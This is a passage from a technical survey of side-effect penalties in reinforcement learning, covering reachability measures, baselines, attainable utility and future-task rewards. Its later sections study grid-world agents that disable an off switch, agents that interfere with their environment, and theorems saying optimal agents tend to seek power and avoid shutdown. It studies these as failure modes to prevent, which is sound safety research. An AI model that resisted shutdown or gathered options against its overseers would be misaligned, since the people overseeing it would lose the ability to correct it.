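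They prove that adding a constant κ to every reward is equivalent to adding κ times the survival probability to the objective. The constant therefore acts as the size of a penalty. If the designer adds 1 to every reward in the gate example and only the crossing counts as a violation, working in the Hall returns 18 and crossing returns 20(1 − δ), so the smallest effective δ falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The equivalence also explains why the method needs nonnegative rewards. For a benchmark with both positive and negative rewards, Milosevic and colleagues had to add a positive constant first.

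Their main test was a simulated human body with 90 muscles, which had to walk without exceeding limits on speed, joint torque and the force of its steps. The gait matched human data about as well as that of a specialized method. Their method reached its best match after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the specialized method, though each figure comes from only three runs. Results were mixed on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, which limits total cost. In a task called CarButton, one of their algorithms either exceeded the cost limit or earned very little reward, depending on the setting.

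The mathematical explanation for the mixed results is that further violations hardly reduce an agent's return once it has probably been terminated. Milosevic and colleagues give a two-state example in which the survival probability stays the same while the total cost grows without limit. They also stress that a low continuation probability discourages an action without prohibiting it.

### Rewards for getting closer

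Some tasks require the agent to reach a goal or return home. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) observes that designers usually encourage this with either a single reward at the goal or a dense reward, given on every step as a proxy for progress. A single reward is hard to find by trial and error, while a dense reward can create local optima, behaviors that every small change makes worse although a much better one exists.

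Suppose the robot is in an alcove 2 metres from the Dock, on the wrong side of a wall. The way round takes ten steps, with the distance to the Dock rising by a metre per step to 6 metres and then falling by a metre per step to zero. The designer subtracts the remaining distance from the reward on every step. At γ = 0.9, staying in the alcove returns −20 and walking round returns about −23.6, so staying is better under this reward. At γ = 0.99, the returns are −200 and about −32, so walking round is far better, but a learner that tries a few steps towards the exit only sees its reward fall. If the designer instead uses the negative distance as a potential, the dense signal no longer changes which policy is best, and the reward for arriving must be large enough by itself to make walking round worthwhile.

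An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents*, calculate how large the goal reward must be. They consider an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead with an accurate model, takes the first step of its best plan and then plans again. Transitions are deterministic and rewards are nonnegative. To guarantee arrival within J steps, they require γᴶ times the goal reward to exceed the return of every plan that misses the goal. For a robot in the Hall that should go back to the Dock, with γ = 0.9, J = 10 and plans of ten steps, the best plan that misses the Dock crosses the gate and returns 6.5, so the goal reward must be above 18.7.

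The condition makes every plan that reaches the goal better than every plan that doesn't, but it does not make early arrival better than late arrival. Suppose γ = 1, which their setting allows, and the robot's run ends at the Dock with a reward of 20, more than the 10 it could earn in ten steps by crossing. Its best plan is to work in the Hall for nine steps and then go back, for a total of 27.2. After each step it plans again and finds that working for nine more steps is still best, so it never returns. At γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces the goal reward by a tenth, so the robot goes back at once. Guaranteeing arrival therefore also requires that delay reduce the goal reward by more than the agent can earn by waiting.

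When outcomes are uncertain, no goal reward can guarantee arrival. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) aim for a minimum probability of reaching the goal safely. They argue against including that aim in the reward, because an agent that gets useful feedback only at the goal and must also keep its costs down may stay near its starting point. Instead, they compute a discounted value that gives a proven lower bound on the probability of safe arrival. For a long route the bound can be far too low, because discounting shrinks it as it does a reachability score. They therefore divide the bound by an estimate of the average discount over successful runs, which brings it closer to the true probability but makes it an approximation.

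Both groups report better results in simulation when they treat reaching the goal as a requirement and minimize cost separately. The method of So and colleagues, which assumes deterministic dynamics, reached the goal about as often as existing methods at up to 57 per cent lower cost. Pan and colleagues report lower costs and more frequent safe arrival in environments with random disturbances.

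## Penalising lost access relative to a baseline

Most of the penalties so far apply to any lost access, no matter who caused the loss. Suppose the owner decides to dismantle the Dock while the robot is working in the Hall. The robot will be penalized once the Dock is gone, so it has a reason to stop the owner. A designer who wants to penalize only the robot's own effects has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

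In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues do this by replacing the task reward r with

r − β · d(s_t; b_t)

Here s_t is the state at step t, b_t is the baseline, d measures how far s_t falls short of b_t, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The designer has to choose b_t and d, and a poor choice of either can give the agent a new incentive to behave badly.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid world called Sushi, where a conveyor belt carries a piece of sushi to a person who will eat it. The agent's task is only to reach a goal on the other side. In the starting state nobody has eaten the sushi, so the penalty rises when the person eats it, and the agent can prevent this by pushing the sushi off the belt. The researchers call this interference. On the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2021, Krakovna added that an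 agent with this incentive might try to gain control of its environment to keep people from eliminating options.

The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in at step t if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, where the agent undoes the result of its own task. In the Vase environment, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

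With the stepwise inaction baseline, b_t is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on the last step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has no incentive to put it back.

This baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, doing nothing on the step before impact would not save it, so the agent receives no penalty when it breaks. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what would follow from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing further. Comparing the two futures reveals the difference as soon as the agent drops the vase.

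### Unreachability and relative reachability

The measure d can be unreachability, which uses the reachability score R defined earlier:

d_UR(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

This is zero if the agent is certain to be able to get to the baseline state, at least without discounting, and 1 if it can never get there. Relative reachability instead looks at every state x that the agent could have reached from the baseline:

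d_RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. The maximum ensures that only losses count, so a state that has become easier to reach cannot make up for one that the agent can no longer reach.

Suppose γ_r = 1 and the robot crosses the gate from the Hall, where doing nothing would have left it in the Hall.

| State to reach | R from the Hall | R from the Yard | Loss |
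|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yard | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Relative reachability averages the losses to 2/3. Unreachability is 1, because the robot cannot get back to the Hall. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalised only once, since on the next step doing nothing would also leave it in the Yard. With the starting state or the inaction baseline, the robot is penalised on every step it spends in the Yard, which affects how large β has to be.

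The difference between 1 and 2/3 matters when the agent can cause losses of different sizes, but hardly matters for a single loss, because the designer can adjust β. With the starting state as the baseline, the unreachability penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. A stepwise baseline would penalise each separate breakage, but an agent that knocked over a shelf holding all 100 vases in one step would still receive the same penalty as for breaking one.

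Relative reachability rises with the damage, but each breakage adds less than the one before. If none of the 100 vases can be mended, there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements of whole and broken vases, and each breakage halves the number the agent can still reach. After k breakages the measure is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and nearly 1 for a hundred. The tenth vase adds only about 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine has almost no reason to be careful with the rest. A designer could avoid this by averaging over fewer, broader goals. Krakovna mentions on AXRP that the measure could use sets of states instead of single states. With one goal per vase, "this vase is whole", every breakage would add 1/100.

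A third grid world, Box, tests this with the box described earlier. The shortest path to the goal pushes the box into a corner, while a longer path leaves it movable. The unreachability penalty is the same for both paths, so an agent with that penalty takes the shorter one, whereas the relative reachability penalty is higher for the shorter path.

### The grid-world experiment

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with tabular Q-learning and combined every baseline with every measure. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with the share of random actions falling to zero over the first 9,000. They used γ_r = 0.99 and γ_r = 1, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They got the outcomes of doing nothing from a perfect model of the environment.

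Each environment also had a performance measure, hidden from the agent, that gave 1 for the desired behavior and 0 for the unwanted behavior being tested for, such as interference or pushing the box into the corner. The table shows which combinations led to the desired behavior when the penalty counted only losses.

| Environment | Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
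| Sushi | unreachability | yes | yes | yes |
| Sushi | relative reachability | no | yes | yes |
| Vase | either measure, γ_r = 0.99 | yes | no | yes |
| Vase | either measure, γ_r = 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Box | unreachability | no | no | no |
| Box | relative reachability | yes | yes | yes |

Attainable utility, the subject of the next section, gave mostly the same results as relative reachability.

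Agents without a penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box, so only Box tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect that the agent would otherwise cause. The other two environments test whether the penalty itself causes problems, and a bad combination there reduced the score from nearly perfect to zero. Even a small penalty was probably enough to determine the agent's behaviour in those environments, because moving was free and the agent received its reward of 50 whether or not it misbehaved.

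Discounting changed the outcome in Vase because an agent that has saved the vase would need a few steps to break it. The inaction baseline compares the agent's state with one in which the vase is broken. At γ_r = 0.99, the delay makes the reachability of that state slightly less than 1, so the agent receives a small penalty on every step until it puts the vase back. At γ_r = 1, the delay has no effect, so there is no penalty and the agent doesn't put the vase back. If the penalty counts gains in reachability as well as losses, relative reachability leads to offsetting even at γ_r = 1, because saving the vase makes new states reachable.

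The same thing happens at the gate. At γ_r = 0.9, the reachability of the Dock is 0.1 lower for a robot in the Hall than for one that never left the Dock, so the robot in the Hall receives a relative reachability penalty of β/30 per step. If β is above 24, this penalty exceeds the 0.8 the robot earns by working, and it stays at the Dock. At γ_r = 1, working in the Hall brings no penalty.

The table's "yes" for unreachability with the starting-state baseline on the Sushi test is misleading. No action could restore the starting arrangement, so the penalty was constant and had no influence on the agent. If pushing the sushi aside did let the agent get back to the start, the same penalty would favour pushing it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* isolates irreversibility more cleanly by pairing each irreversible task with a twin that has the same layout, rewards and penalties, and differs only in whether the agent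 is strong enough to escape from a trap. Designers of side-effect tests could build pairs in the same way.

Krakovna and colleagues also picked β using the hidden performance measure. For each penalty and environment, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest performance over the last 100 episodes. This makes the failures more convincing than the successes. Unreachability failed in Box even at its best β, while relative reachability's success there shows only that a good value exists. A designer who had a measure of the desired behavior to tune β with could put that measure in the reward instead of using the penalty.

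### When the agent should undo its effects

Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline passed every test at both discount factors. Krakovna and colleagues preferred that baseline but gave it up two years later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent receives no further penalty for leaving the door open and has no reason to take the extra step of closing it.

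Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, but in this case the designer wants it. The agent never opens the door in the inaction baseline and the vase survives, so an agent that has opened it has a reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode.

Their paper also defines interference precisely. When the task reward is set to zero, only the side-effect term remains. There is an interference incentive if some policy then does better from the starting state than the baseline policy. An agent with no task should follow the default and leave the sushi on the belt.

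They prove that their own method, which rewards an agent for being able to complete possible future tasks, has no such incentive in deterministic environments. The result carries over to relative reachability. If the agent needs n steps to reach some goal and would need m steps from the baseline, the future-task reward for that goal is min(γⁿ, γᵐ), and relative reachability charges

max(γᵐ − γⁿ, 0) = γᵐ − min(γⁿ, γᵐ)

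The agent cannot change γᵐ, so lowering the charge and raising the reward come to the same thing.

The vase on the belt is then a problem again, since the inaction baseline encourages the agent to put it back. Krakovna argues on AXRP that the task reward was badly designed, because it gave the agent credit once for taking the vase off the belt instead of at every step on which the vase was whole. In the first version of the environment, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect the reward. Krakovna stopped this by making a returned vase impossible to catch, which she calls "a bit of a hack".

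Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give three reasons why rewarding the finished state is not enough. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of that state. Many tasks have no finished state and give reward gradually. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could undo anything except what follows from reaching the goal, so it could close a door it had opened but not break a vase it had saved. This requires a clear goal state and a causal graph, and they leave tasks that lack either as an open problem.

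*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests a compromise based on time. The agent chooses a plan of several steps, and the penalty compares the result with that of doing nothing over the same period. The agent then has a reason to close a door it has just opened, but not to reverse something it did years ago that other people's decisions now depend on. The penalty still doesn't cover effects that appear after the plan ends. Krakovna considered a similar approach, resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes a subtask, but found it ad hoc. She still thinks some kind of reset is needed, because a world in which the agent has done nothing for years becomes less and less relevant to the present one.

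### Doing nothing when inaction is dangerous

Every inaction baseline assumes that doing nothing is sensible. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road crashes. If a crash is the baseline at every moment, the car receives no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, since a crash would have spilled it too. Krakovna and colleagues gave this example in 2018 and suggested "keep following the road" as a better default, but noted that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. Starting the baseline earlier doesn't necessarily help because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent may take over a car that is already moving.

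In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues answered that the baseline need not be safe, because its purpose is to separate the agent's effects from everything else. They reasoned that if the default has bad results, the agent did not cause them. This works for the sushi example, where the agent is a bystander, but not for the driver, because comparing the agent's actions with a baseline that includes a crash can miss harm the agent causes.

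Rollouts have a version of the same problem. A robot that jumps must act to land safely, but an inaction rollout simulates it doing nothing after takeoff and so predicts a fall. Lindner and colleagues would instead simulate the agent's own policy. The prediction would then include the landing, but it would also change whenever the agent learned something new.

More recent work often lets people specify the default. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares an action, such as a payment or a database write, with a null action specified in advance in a contract. The action has side effects if it changes a listed outside system and the agent cannot freely reverse the change by itself within the contract's limits on time and cost. This defines "doing nothing" for a software agent that can simply not send a payment, but a car has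 no equivalent. A more promising default for the car is to hand control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal of this kind by Kosoy (2021), in which the baseline is an agent that always delegates to a human. Kosoy uses this baseline to judge performance, however, and someone designing a penalty would still have to predict what the person would do.

### Chance and chaos

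Krakovna and colleagues' proof covers only deterministic environments. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody comes in and eats the sushi. The agent should let them eat it if they come, and otherwise leave it alone. If the baseline averages over both cases, the sushi is 90 per cent likely to survive, so the agent is penalised when the person eats it and would do better to take it away. The baseline should instead reflect what would have happened on this occasion. A program can work this out in a simulator by rerunning the episode with the same random numbers, but this is not possible in the real world.

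A learned model might fill the gap. *Look Back* (2026) trains "counterfactual world models" that predict what would have happened under a different action. The aim is to speed up learning by helping the agent tell the effects of its action from luck. In one test, standard methods deteriorated quickly as the environment became more random, while an agent with exact counterfactuals converged faster and more steadily. A side-effects penalty would need similar predictions, though over much longer periods if the baseline began at the start of the episode.

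Lindner and colleagues worry that even a perfect prediction would not help in a chaotic environment, where tiny differences grow. If every movement eventually changes the weather, every movement produces a large deviation. A high β then stops the agent from doing anything, while a low β permits real harm as well as changes in the weather. Better prediction makes this worse because the agent foresees more of the consequences. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all outside disturbances, but in 2021 they knew of no method that did so. Averaging also caused the problem in the sushi example, so the two remedies conflict unless the designer can decide which chance events belong to the baseline and which to average over.

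### Which losses matter

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so it penalises losing access to a thousand arrangements of gravel more than losing access to the only state in which the family photographs survive. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018 and suggested weighting states differently, with weights that the agent could learn from human feedback.

Lindner and colleagues think that finding the right weights would not be enough. They imagine an AI running a chemical plant, with a reward for output and a penalty for the mass of waste. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the weight of the penalty doesn't help, since the plant either shuts down or risks releasing poison. Naiff and Goel retell a more extreme argument, that slightly disturbing the planets' orbits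 is a bigger change than killing every human being if change is measured by the mass displaced over a billion years.

Krakovna agrees that a useful measure probably can't be neutral about values. On AXRP she suggests putting the values into the description of the state, making it as coarse as possible while still including every difference people care about. That description would omit the position of an air molecule, for example, and special weights might then be unnecessary. This loses part of the original appeal, which was to avoid specifying what people want. Krakovna is unsure how much easier the remaining problem is, but she expects a separate penalty to be easier to interpret than a single learned reward for everything.

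*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but replaces reachability with values that the agent estimates by imagining situations. The penalty applies only to effects with negative value, so the agent could improve on the baseline without being penalised. How well this works depends on whether the imagined situations include the relevant harm.

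### Avoiding the comparison of all states

In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used a universal value function approximator, a single network that takes the goal as an input and so estimates the value of many goals. The program samples a few possible goals on each step instead of comparing every pair of states in a table. In grid worlds, the resulting agents avoided both side effects and interference. But an error in the network can make a lost state look reachable, which would not happen with a complete table in a deterministic world.

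*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) raises a more basic objection to impact measures. They require the agent to observe the state, but advanced agents will work in open-ended environments that nobody can fully observe. A faster algorithm would not help an agent measure its impact on things it cannot observe.

Developers of language-model agents have mostly taken a different route. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), they have asked about unwanted changes mainly when testing an agent, for example by replacing its real tools with a language model that imitates them, and less often during training. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes reversibility classes for an agent's actions. *POLAR* (2026) goes further and gives each tool call a score between 0 and 1 for how far the agent can undo it, using notes that people have written about the tools:

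| What the notes say about the call | Score |
|---|---|
| another tool reverses it | w |
| another tool makes up for it, with a loss | w · (1 − loss) |
| reversible only within a limit | w if the limit still holds, otherwise 0 |
| it uses something up or affects the outside world | 0 |

Here w is a weight from the notes. If w is 1 and canceling an order forfeits a fifth of its value, the order scores 0.8. After a series of calls, a program searches backward for tools that undo them and reports both a hard verdict and the accumulated loss. This takes much less computation than comparing states, and people can use the weights to specify which losses matter. But somebody has to know how each tool behaves, just as the designer of the gate penalty had to know that the gate opens one way.

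### Finding the weight of the penalty

A designer without a hidden performance measure has to find β some other way. Krakovna suggested on AXRP starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that a single reduction may take the agent straight from inaction to harm. The usable range is wide in the gate example, where any β between about 0.4 and 24 keeps the robot working in the Hall, given relative reachability, the inaction baseline, and γ and γ_r both at 0.9. Krakovna also found a range of good values in Box, but doesn't know whether this holds in more complex environments. She would tune the weight in a simulation that resembles the real setting.

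Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight during use, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a harmless one. This controls the long-run rate of harm but cannot restore anything the agent destroys while the weight is still too low.

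## Preserving the ability to do other tasks, and whose ability it is

Relative reachability measures which states an agent could still reach. People usually care about this because they may want the agent to do something else later. A designer could instead measure how well the agent could still do other tasks. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) consider a designer who has specified the wrong reward. For example, a factory robot with a faulty reward breaks an expensive machine. The designer then corrects the reward, but the robot can't do the right job without the machine. Nobody knows beforehand what the corrected reward will be, so Turner and colleagues penalize the robot for changing how well it could do under many different rewards. They call this attainable utility preservation.

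### Charging for changes in ability

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which the agent never has to pursue. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of type R_i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did nothing but pursue R_i. The penalty compares each action with ∅, the action of doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

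The agent then learns from the reward

r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s), where scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

The scale is the agent's total ability if it does nothing, assuming that the auxiliary rewards are positive. Dividing the penalty by this scale keeps it the same if every auxiliary reward is multiplied by ten. It also makes the penalty for destroying all of the agent's abilities exactly λ. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which left the agent with no abilities. Finishing the task therefore returned 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never finished.

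In the gate example, suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, one each for the Dock, the Hall and the Yard. Each gives 1 for every step the robot spends in that place. The robot is in the Hall, γ is 0.9, and working counts as doing nothing because it leaves the robot where it is.

| Auxiliary reward for being in | Q if it works | Q if it goes back | Q if it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| the Dock | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
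| the Hall | 10 | 9.1 | 1 |
| the Yard | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 |
| Penalty divided by scale | 0 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

Crossing incurs about seven times the penalty of going back. Because the comparison restarts at every step, the robot incurs the crossing penalty only once, and any λ above 2.9 keeps it in the Hall.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proved a bound that explains why reversible moves are penalized so little. If the agent can move between two states in either direction within k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its best returns from the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, this bound is 1 for states one step apart, while the difference can be as large as 10 for an irreversible move.

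Krakovna and colleagues showed in a later version of their 2018 paper that two changes turn this measure into relative reachability. The first is to use one auxiliary reward per state, which gives 1 the first time the agent reaches that state and nothing afterward, so that the best return under it is the state's reachability score. The second is to penalize only decreases in ability. Neither change is required, and the designer can use far fewer auxiliary rewards than there are states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues imagine training a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using those three skills as the auxiliary set when the robot gets a more ambitious job. In 2026, Overman and Bayati generalized the method further by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions.

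More surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards did not have to be meaningful. Turner and colleagues generated each reward function by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 of these reward functions, but five were enough in a grid world where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. If the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, an enormous number of random reward functions should be necessary before one happened to favor leaving the box movable. They conclude that such abilities are correlated, as everyday experience suggests. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves it.

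### SafeLife

Those grid worlds had dozens of states and one possible side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. The environment has billions of states, and a small disturbance can spread. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that both relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

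Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for building gray patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green cells did not affect the reward, and the side-effect score measured how far they ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

Random numbers for billions of states would have been impossible to learn from, so the researchers used a single auxiliary reward that they also learned:

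1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps while a program recorded what it observed.
2. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, learned to reduce each observation to one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
3. A second network spent a million steps learning the Q-values for this reward.
4. The agent trained on the task for the remaining 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

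The comparison was with PPO, a standard algorithm, trained for the same total number of steps without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

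The largest reduction in side effects came on the only task the researchers used to tune their settings. In further runs on that task, the agent caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28 per cent in the earlier runs, so the figures depend a good deal on which levels the program generates. The researchers also tested the agents on the same levels they used for training.

With a simpler penalty for every difference from the starting state, the agent did better on side effects in two of the static tasks but received less reward. In tasks where new cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually received no reward. Attainable utility preservation let an agent push crates around with little penalty because it could push them back.

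It isn't clear why a single reward with no intended meaning should protect green cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the best return under almost any reward, so one reward can represent the rest. But if that fully explained the result, adding more auxiliary rewards should do no harm, and the method performed poorly with more than two. In the small grid worlds, adding them had reduced side effects. Turner and colleagues also consider whether the penalty acted as reward shaping, since once it began, their agent learned its task faster than PPO did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the penalty can reduce damage with little overhead in a complicated environment, but weaker evidence that it does so by preserving the agent's abilities. The usable range of λ was also narrow. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

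### Paying for future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2020 and paid the agent for what it could still do. They treat the current task as the first of two. On each step, there is a chance of 1 − γ that the current task ends and an unknown second task begins from wherever the agent has left things. The second task is to reach some goal state i, for a reward of 1. While the first task continues, the agent therefore receives an extra

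β(1 − γ) Σ F(i) R(s; i)

where F(i) is the probability that i is the next goal, and R(s; i) is its reachability with γ_r = γ. When the first task ends, the agent receives the same amount without the factor 1 − γ.

If each of the three places is equally likely to be the next goal and γ is 0.9, the weighted sum is 0.93 in the Hall, 0.90 at the Dock and 0.33 in the Yard. The robot stays out of the Yard if β is above 3.7. A reward for being able to return to the start is a special case with only one possible future task.

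This payment creates an incentive to interfere. In Krakovna and colleagues' smallest example, the default action takes the agent from a first state to a second, from which it cannot return, while another action keeps it in the first. Leaving out what the two plans have in common, the future-task reward is

- γβF₂ for following the default
- γβ(F₁ + γF₂) for staying in the first state

where F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities that each state is the next goal. Staying pays more whenever F₁ is greater than (1 − γ)F₂. At γ = 0.9, the agent departs from the default unless the second state is at least ten times as likely as the first to be the next goal. It has no task that requires this, and if the default change were a person eating lunch, the agent would take the lunch away.

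Their remedy compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default from the start. Both head for the same future goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The agent receives the reward for reaching the goal only when both have arrived. In a deterministic environment, no plan can then earn more of this reward than following the default, so the agent gains nothing by keeping goals reachable that would otherwise have become unreachable.

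Encoding Reachability Constraints in Reinforcement Learning Rewards tests the reward in four kinds of grid world. The Sushi and Box environments were similar to the earlier versions. In the vase environment, the vase now stood on the shortest path to the goal. In a new environment, the agent had to collect two or three coins with boxes in the way, and could save time by pushing boxes where nobody could retrieve them. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode.

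| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return failed when the task required an irreversible action, such as collecting a coin that then disappears. The future-task reward without a baseline led the agent to take the sushi. With a baseline, the future-task reward avoided both failures. The exact method ran out of memory with three coins. In that setting, the network version still caused about a third as much damage as an ordinary agent.

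These results are more convincing than those from 2018 in one respect, because Krakovna and colleagues chose β without using a hidden measure of good behavior. They took the highest value at which the agent still earned full reward on its current task, or 90 per cent of it for the network version, and a designer could do the same in practice.

### What happens to the off switch

*Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the future-task reward depends on the agent's own ability to complete later tasks. Relative reachability and attainable utility also depend on the agent's own abilities, which matters in two cases. If the robot locks its owner out of the Hall and keeps the key, it loses no abilities, so none of these measures counts the owner's loss. If the owner tries to switch the robot off, the robot stands to lose every ability it has.

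When Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility, they built a grid world to test the second case. The episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off switch, and two steps are too few to reach the goal. The right behavior is to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in this environment, which they call Survival Incentive. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to disable the switch when they penalized only decreases in ability, but not when they penalized any change. Under this baseline the agent is off and can reach nothing, so an agent that is still running cannot have less ability than the baseline, and a penalty on decreases is always zero. If increases also count, continuing to run is a large deviation.

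This is why Turner and colleagues penalize changes in both directions, although a designer would not normally object to an agent becoming more capable of the right task. Their test gave the same result, but only when the agent looked several steps ahead. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is on, and γ is 0.996, losing that reward for good lowers the return by 250. But an agent that does nothing on the first step could still disable the off-switch on the second, so the best returns after disabling it and after doing nothing differ by only 1. Turner and colleagues solved this by simulating nine steps of inaction after each option, which left the agent running if it had disabled the switch and switched off if it had done nothing.

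The starting-state baseline protected the switch in Krakovna and colleagues' experiment but not in Turner and colleagues'. The weight on the penalty may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 and report that this baseline protected the switch only when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues chose each β by its score on the hidden performance measure, so they would have found a larger value if one worked.

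Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting every change also discourages an agent from making improvements that people want. They add that the pattern did not hold in another environment, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. The penalty also protects the switch only if the simulated future includes the shutdown. If the owner won't press the switch until next month, disabling it today barely changes what the agent could do, because an agent pursuing any auxiliary reward could always disable it later.

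The future-task reward with a baseline probably does not protect the switch either. In deterministic environments, it produces the same incentives as relative reachability that counts only decreases. If the agent would be off by default, no future task gives any reward, but the current task still gives the agent a reason to keep running.

### The power-seeking theorems

An agent might resist shutdown even if it isn't rewarded for keeping options open, because staying on helps with most goals. Some researchers have expected this of any highly intelligent agent, while others, including LeCun and Zador, have suggested that the worry comes from thinking of machines as people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to show that the structure of an environment alone can produce this tendency.

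They define the power of a state as the average best return over a whole distribution of reward functions, leaving out the reward for the state where the agent already is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions R, and the factor in front keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each of the three places in the gate example gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The Yard then has a power of 1/2, the average of one reward. From the Hall, the robot can go straight to the best place and stay there, so the Hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three rewards.

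The theorems then involve counting the ways to reassign any reward function's values to different states. The rewards for the gate are roughly 0, 0.8 and 1, which can be assigned to the Dock, the Hall and the Yard in six ways. In four of the six, the highest reward is at the Dock or in the Hall, and an optimal robot never settles in the Yard. If we replace the Yard with a state in which the robot is off, then by the same count most assignments favor avoiding shutdown. The majority grows when there are more places to stay. If "off" is one of 100 reachable states in which an agent could remain, it is the best in only 1 per cent of assignments.

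The same tendency can be useful. Turner and colleagues note that optimal policies will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options. A designer cannot easily keep this benefit while removing the resistance to shutdown, because both come from the value of having more options.

#### What the theorems assume about γ

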